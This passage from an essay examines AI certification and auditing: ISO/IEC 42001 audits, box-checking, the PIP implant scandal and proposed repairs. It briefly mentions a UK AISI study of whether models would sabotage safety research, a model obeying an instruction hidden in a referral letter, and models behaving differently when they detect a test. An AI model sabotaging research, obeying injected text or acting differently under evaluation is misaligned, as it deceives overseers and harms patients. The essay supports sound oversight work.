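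Specialists and public institutes have more direct experience. The contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage and published their method.

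An established firm could use some of this work. The AI Security Institute began releasing more of its own test software in June 2026, but software is easier to copy than the experience of the people who use it. The labs have the best access, since they can test any version of a model at any time and compare the results with real use.

Size shouldn't stop the established firms from catching up. A team of 30 would be about as large as METR but only 0.1% of TÜV SÜD's staff. Recruiting 30 good people would be harder, because labs and public institutes want the same people. A firm would also need access to models its team could practise on. A law that required labs to admit qualified testers would help, but a firm might have to build its team before it could qualify.

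### What the established firms can add

The firms' main reply is that they know plants, vehicles and hospitals better than model evaluators do. TÜV AUSTRIA says it has successfully used its method on industrial applications, driver assistance and medical diagnosis. Its position paper gives no results from these projects, so readers can't tell which faults the tests found or missed.

The argument for using established firms is convincing when a frontier model does a defined job. Suppose a hospital uses one to draft the list of medicines that each patient takes home. This use is narrow enough for a tester to sample real cases. A tester who knows hospitals would include patients with kidney disease, for whom a normal dose can be dangerous, and would set a much stricter limit on tenfold overdoses than on misspelt names.

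Knowledge of the hospital helps with TÜV AUSTRIA's first two requirements, defining how the model will be used and how well it must perform. Experts on the model would still have to work out how it might fail, for example by following an instruction hidden in a referral letter.

The result would also go out of date when the lab changed the model. Nessler and colleagues say that only a new statistical test can measure the effect of an update. A yearly audit is too slow if the lab updates the model every month. The hospital could ask the lab for a frozen version, or have the assessor repeat the test before each update reaches patients. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when important assumptions behind them no longer hold, which would suit this case.

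Sector knowledge is much less useful for deciding whether a lab should release the model. Knowing how nurses check prescriptions doesn't help an assessor find out whether the model can write a computer virus, and it reveals little about how the model behaves inside the lab, before it reaches any hospital. The advantage may also not last, because a specialist evaluator could hire a hospital pharmacist for a month, which is probably easier than hiring an experienced frontier evaluator.

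Established firms are currently better placed to test systems built on frontier models than to lead tests of the models themselves. They could still join a consortium that audits a lab, but the audit report would have to clearly state the limits of their work, because a customer who saw the TÜV name might assume that the firm had tested the model too.

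## Does a certificate show safety or only paperwork?

Even a competent, independent assessor can issue a certificate that gives customers little information about whether an AI system is safe. Critics call this box-checking. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of frontier labs but worry that these could become a "checkbox exercise". The term is usually an insult, but it can be defined precisely.

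### What box-checking means

An assessment is box-checking if an unsafe system would have received the same result, however much or little paperwork is involved. A laboratory test that every system passes is box-checking, while reading documents is useful if an unsafe system's documents would have been different.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 hiring tools treat older applicants fairly, and that an assessor passes 95% of the fair tools. If the assessor also passes 95% of the unfair ones, then 80% of certified tools are fair, and a buyer has learned nothing from the certificate. If it passes only 20% of the unfair ones, 76 fair tools and 4 unfair tools get certificates, so 95% of certified tools are fair. In general:

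odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of safe systems ÷ pass rate of unsafe systems)

In the second case, the odds rise from 4:1 to 19:1. In a pure box-checking exercise, the two pass rates are equal, so the odds don't change.

The definition applies to one question at a time. An audit might be worthless for finding age bias but still useful for checking whether a company answers complaints.

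When a certificate shows only paperwork, vague requirements are often the cause. If a standard only requires a company to "manage bias appropriately", a company with a biased tool can comply by describing how it manages bias. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls for requirements with clear and explicit criteria. But it acknowledges that a general standard may not be able to set accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. Such a standard would mostly govern how a provider chooses and justifies its own threshold.

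Another cause is reading about tests instead of running them. Buscemi and colleagues separate controls, such as procedures and documentation, from tests of how a system behaves, and consider both necessary. Five of their seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, but all seven checks for human oversight are controls. Even some of the tests are worded as questions about whether somebody has tested the system, such as whether adversarial testing "is conducted", which a hurried assessor could answer from the provider's own report.

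The client may also choose a scope that leaves out its riskiest product. And an assessment made on a single date can become wrong a month later, after an update.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is the main example because so many assessors now sell certificates for it. Those certifiers are themselves subject to two standards, the general ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the AI-specific ISO/IEC 42006. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to make these audits more consistent and credible (ISO, 2025). The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, is a checklist for certifiers that want accreditation and sets out clauses from both standards.

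The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read how the company has designed its management system, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and decide whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the system works and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Their methods include interviews, observation, and review of documents and records. The list is open-ended, so auditors may also test a model, but these clauses don't require it.

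The auditors look at samples and must warn the client that this makes their conclusions uncertain. The client has to correct any major failure before it gets a certificate, but an acceptable plan to correct a minor one is enough. The certifier then visits at least once a calendar year and repeats the full audit in the third year.

What a certificate shows depends heavily on the statement of applicability, in which the company lists the controls it uses. The company defines the scope, but the certifier must make sure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The company could presumably still certify the division that makes its chatbot and leave out the one that makes its hiring tool, as long as the certificate made this clear.

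The company may also say that source code or raw data are too confidential for the auditors to see. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that material, and call off the audit if it can't.

The certificate gives the company's name and sites, the standard, the dates, the scope and the version of the statement of applicability. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. A company may not print the certifier's mark on its software's packaging.

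#### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006 mostly deals with auditors' competence and independence. Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. As a group, they must understand machine learning, bias and the client's sector. They must also be able to trace an incident that seriously harmed someone to the part of the management system that failed.

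Someone with one year of AI experience can probably tell when a company has no plan for bias, but may miss flaws in the design of its bias test.

The rules on advice go further than those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A certifier may not consult for its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may lecture on public courses, but this exemption doesn't cover in-house training for a client. A certifier also may not outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits, even if it lacks AI experts.

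The human resources software company Workday (2025) announced in June that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. In the announcement, an executive at another assessor, Coalfire, praised Workday's governance and its "clear documentation and evidence". This is reasonable praise for a management system, but a job applicant could not learn from the certificate whether Workday's tools are fair.

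#### Why it does not show compliance with the AI Act

ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditors check whether the company has a way of meeting its legal duties, but they don't rule on whether it has met them.

ISO/IEC 42001 also has a different purpose from the AI Act. JRC research found that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. For example, a bias that applicants are unlikely to discover may pose little risk to the company but a large risk to the applicants.

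*EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) of the certifier BSI, compares ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers, according to BSI |
|---|---|
| A strategy for legal compliance | Nothing equivalent |
| Design control and testing for each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the company can select |
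| Procedures for managing data | Controls the company can select |
| Monitoring of each system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing equivalent |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing equivalent |

EN 18286, a European standard written for Article 17, now fills these gaps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard published in support of the Act. The EU cited it in the Official Journal in October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its definition of quality includes fundamental rights, so it covers people affected by the system, such as a rejected applicant, as well as the paying customer.

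Even a certificate for EN 18286 would not show that a particular system is accurate or fair. Naderi and colleagues point out that the standard is not a procedure for assessing products, and that separate standards will cover risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. BSI sells training and certification, so it would gain if clients decided they needed both standards. Its slides also promote a testing service by wrongly claiming that every provider or deployer of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment. Most high-risk uses go through internal control instead.

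### A hiring tool with a complete risk register

Suppose the company that ranks job applicants applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its risk register has 62 entries, each with an owner, a rating, a control and a review date. Entry 17 is age discrimination, and its control is a quarterly test in which an engineer changes the date of birth on 500 CVs and compares the rankings.

The auditors ask for the last four test reports. All four show no difference between older and younger applicants. The engineer can explain the procedure, and the minutes show that managers discussed the results. The auditors find nothing wrong with entry 17, and the company gets its certificate.

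But the model does not use the date of birth. It has learned to give lower scores to applicants who graduated before 1995 or who list old software, so it ranks 58-year-olds below younger people with the same skills. The company's test would show no difference however biased the model was. A fair model would have produced the same four reports, minutes and certificate, so this audit was box-checking for age bias.

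The certificate is still accurate, since the company does run a management system and follow its own procedures. A customer would be wrong only to treat the certificate as evidence about the model.

A better auditor might have asked which parts of a CV the model reads. The rules allow this, because auditors must judge whether the management system is effective. But they would then have to record the failure against a specific requirement of the standard, which is harder when the requirement is general. They also could not tell the company which test to use instead.

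A tester could find the bias in a day or two by making two versions of each CV that differ in every clue to age, including graduation year and early jobs. If the tool shortlisted the younger version in 150 of 500 cases and the older version in 90, the company would need to explain the difference. A fair tool would shortlist both versions about equally often, so this test checks more than paperwork. Autischer and colleagues found a real example of the same problem in the self-certified emotion-recognition system, where technical tests exposed reliability faults that documents alone could have missed.

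### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had documents saying that its breast implants were filled with an approved medical silicone, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body from 1997. Under the procedure PIP had chosen, it assessed the company's quality system and examined the design documents. It made eight visits to PIP's premises between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced. It did not examine the business records or order tests of finished implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told investigators that he had staff hide the evidence before the auditors came. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

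The assessment would have detected a badly organised factory or a poor design. But it gave little evidence about which gel was in the implants, the question that turned out to matter, because the auditors would have seen much the same papers whichever gel was used.

#### What the courts decided

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical-device directive required of a notified body.

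The EU court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps needed to fulfil its duties. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and left national law to determine whether patients could claim damages from them. The German court dismissed the woman's claim in June 2017.

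A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court set aside the Aix ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Further litigation followed. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it did its job properly and that PIP deceived it too.

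The EU ruling leaves assessors with an incentive to read only what the client has prepared. An assessor must investigate further once it has grounds for suspicion, and it is less likely to find any if it looks at nothing else.

#### What the EU changed

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits at least once every three years. It also advised them to check whether a manufacturer had bought enough of each critical raw material to make all the products it sold, a check that might have exposed PIP.

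The Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. During these visits the notified body must normally test samples of the devices or of the production process. The EU also tightened the rules for designating notified bodies.

No known study has measured whether the unannounced audits catch more faulty devices. Such a study would be hard because the EU introduced the audits together with stricter rules on clinical evidence, and many older devices are still on sale under their old certificates. The drawbacks of the new regulation as a whole are easier to see, since manufacturers report longer waits and higher bills.

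### Do certified companies perform better?

ISO/IEC 42001 was published only in December 2023, and no known study has measured whether companies with the certificate have safer AI. In studies of older management-system standards for workplace safety, quality and the environment, certified organisations do somewhat better on average than uncertified ones.

Careful companies may be more likely to apply for certification, which makes its effect harder to measure. Suppose certified factories have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers and uncertified ones have 4.8, a gap of 1.8. If the certified factories already had 4 before they applied, when the others had 5, then a gap of 1 is due to selection. Certification can explain at most the remaining 0.8.

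Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel studied OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workplace safety, using injury records from American workplaces. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20% compared with similar workplaces. This is the most encouraging result for certifiers, because the standard is meant to prevent injuries.

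The evidence for ISO 9001, the quality standard, is weaker on safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (David Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were much more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The study did not measure whether the companies' products got better.

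In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied over 3,000 American facilities. Those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than the others did, after a statistical correction for which facilities chose to join. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann later found that certified facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental results than those that implemented it poorly, a difference that outsiders cannot see from the certificate alone.

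Certificates were not randomly assigned to these companies, so some selection bias probably remains. For example, a factory may apply just after hiring a manager who cares about safety, in which case injuries might have fallen without the certificate. Matching on past injury rates can't fully correct for this.

It is also uncertain how much of this carries over to AI. A factory manager knows when a worker breaks an arm, so a company that starts to record injuries can see what to fix. But the hiring company in the example measured age bias every quarter and found none. A management system helps a company act on problems it can see, and with AI, much of the work is finding the problems.

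An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be useful to a buyer even if the audit changes nothing. If careful developers are more likely to seek certification, a certified developer is more likely to be careful than an uncertified one. The certificate would be a weaker signal once large customers required it and every developer had to get one.

### What paperwork is good for

The best argument for process audits is that testing an AI system once is not enough. Jacobs and colleagues argue that one can only tell over time whether a company follows the processes it has described and whether a changing system still meets the requirements. Someone has to notice the change, decide whether it matters and have the authority to withdraw the system. A company without a management system may have nobody assigned to do this.

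Documents also make later checks easier. In the hiring example, the risk register names the person responsible for age bias and describes the faulty test. If a rejected applicant complained, an inspector could find the mistake in an afternoon. Without the register, the inspector would have to reconstruct what the company had done from old emails and people's memories. The certifier also has to keep its own records on a client for the current three-year cycle plus one more cycle.

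The same documents can support a claim for damages. A company that has listed age discrimination as a serious risk would struggle to convince a court that it was unaware of the risk, though it might use its certificate to argue that it took reasonable care. The certifier's own liability is narrower. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or equivalent cover, but NABCB's checklist notes that "this is not product liability". The cover is for breaches connected with the management-system standard, so an applicant harmed by a biased model may have trouble claiming on it.

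Standards can also improve with use. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes a trial by the Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body. The trial began before ISO had finished ISO/IEC 42001, and one track assessed an organisation against the draft standard. The other reviewed AI products and services to see how management controls connected to evidence about the product. The council then tightened the requirements for the evidence auditors need and clarified the skills they must have.

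The trial also confirmed the complaint about vagueness. The council concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that riskier uses need a companion scheme with testable criteria and rules for sampling. Sartoretto compares this with food safety, where such schemes already exist. For hiring tools, a companion scheme could require the paired-CV test and set the largest acceptable gap. The council accredits certifiers and has an interest in the programme's success, which makes its admission that the standard is not enough by itself somewhat more credible.

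This defence works only if somebody uses the documents. PIP had documents too, but for over a decade nobody compared them with what was in the implants.

### Repairs

#### Unannounced checks

Under the ordinary rules for management systems, the certifier agrees the audit dates with the client and names the auditors early enough for the client to object to them. The certifier can audit at short notice or unannounced after complaints or changes, or when a certificate is suspended, but it must explain beforehand in what circumstances it might do so. Annex VII of the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits but does not mention unannounced ones.

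The evidence for surprise visits is mixed. In Gujarat, unannounced repeat measurements were part of a package that made pollution auditors report far more honestly, although their separate effect is unknown. But a randomised trial in Danish public hospitals, published by Lars Ehlers and colleagues in 2017, found that unannounced inspections uncovered no more problems than announced ones. Surprise probably matters most for things that a client can hide in a few days, such as PIP's barrels of gel, rather than a hospital's shortage of nurses.

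A software company could swap a model in minutes. An assessor could check for this unannounced by buying access as an ordinary customer and comparing the answers with those of the version the company submitted. This would cost little and require no site visit.

#### Tests chosen by the assessor

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria rather than confirm the company's, and to protect those criteria from gaming. This approach would have caught the fault in the hiring tool, because the assessor would not have used the company's test.

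Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that passed an official test but performed far worse in ordinary use. Every manufacturer knew the laboratory test procedure. In 2013 researchers from West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads, and one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that software in the cars detected the laboratory test and cut emissions only then. AI models that can detect tests may also behave differently during them, even if nobody programmed them to.

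When every assessor uses different tests, results are harder to compare, and a client could look for an assessor with easy tests. One solution is to publish a minimum set of tests and have each assessor add others that the client does not know in advance.

#### Expiry when the model changes

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years. The client must report changes that could affect its management system, such as a new owner, new sites or major changes to its processes. A new model is not among the examples, though an auditor would probably want to hear about one. Leaving it out is logical for a certificate about an organisation, but would make no sense if the certificate were about a model's behaviour.

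Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. They propose occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly. No known trial has tested this combination for AI certificates.

The hard part is deciding which changes should end a certificate. If every update did, a developer might put off fixing a security flaw to stay certified. A workable rule might keep the certificate valid after a small update if the system passes an automatic rerun of the original tests, and require a new assessment when the developer changes the underlying model or gives the system new tools.

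#### Published scope

A certifier must disclose a certificate's scope and status to anyone who asks, except in unusual cases, such as for security reasons. Most other information, including the audit report, is confidential. A customer can therefore learn that a certificate covers "the development of recruitment software", but not whether the auditors tested anything.

A more useful public record would list the model version, the controls the company left out, the tests the assessor ran itself, and the pass marks and who set them. Brundage and colleagues also want reports to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance and reasoning, with sensitive details removed from the public version.

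Evidence from other fields is a reason for modest expectations. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the policy in 2019 and found no such benefit. Diners could at least read the grade in the window and eat elsewhere, but job applicants usually have no say in which hiring tool an employer uses. The employer's purchasing staff would have to read the record and reject tools that nobody had tested for bias.
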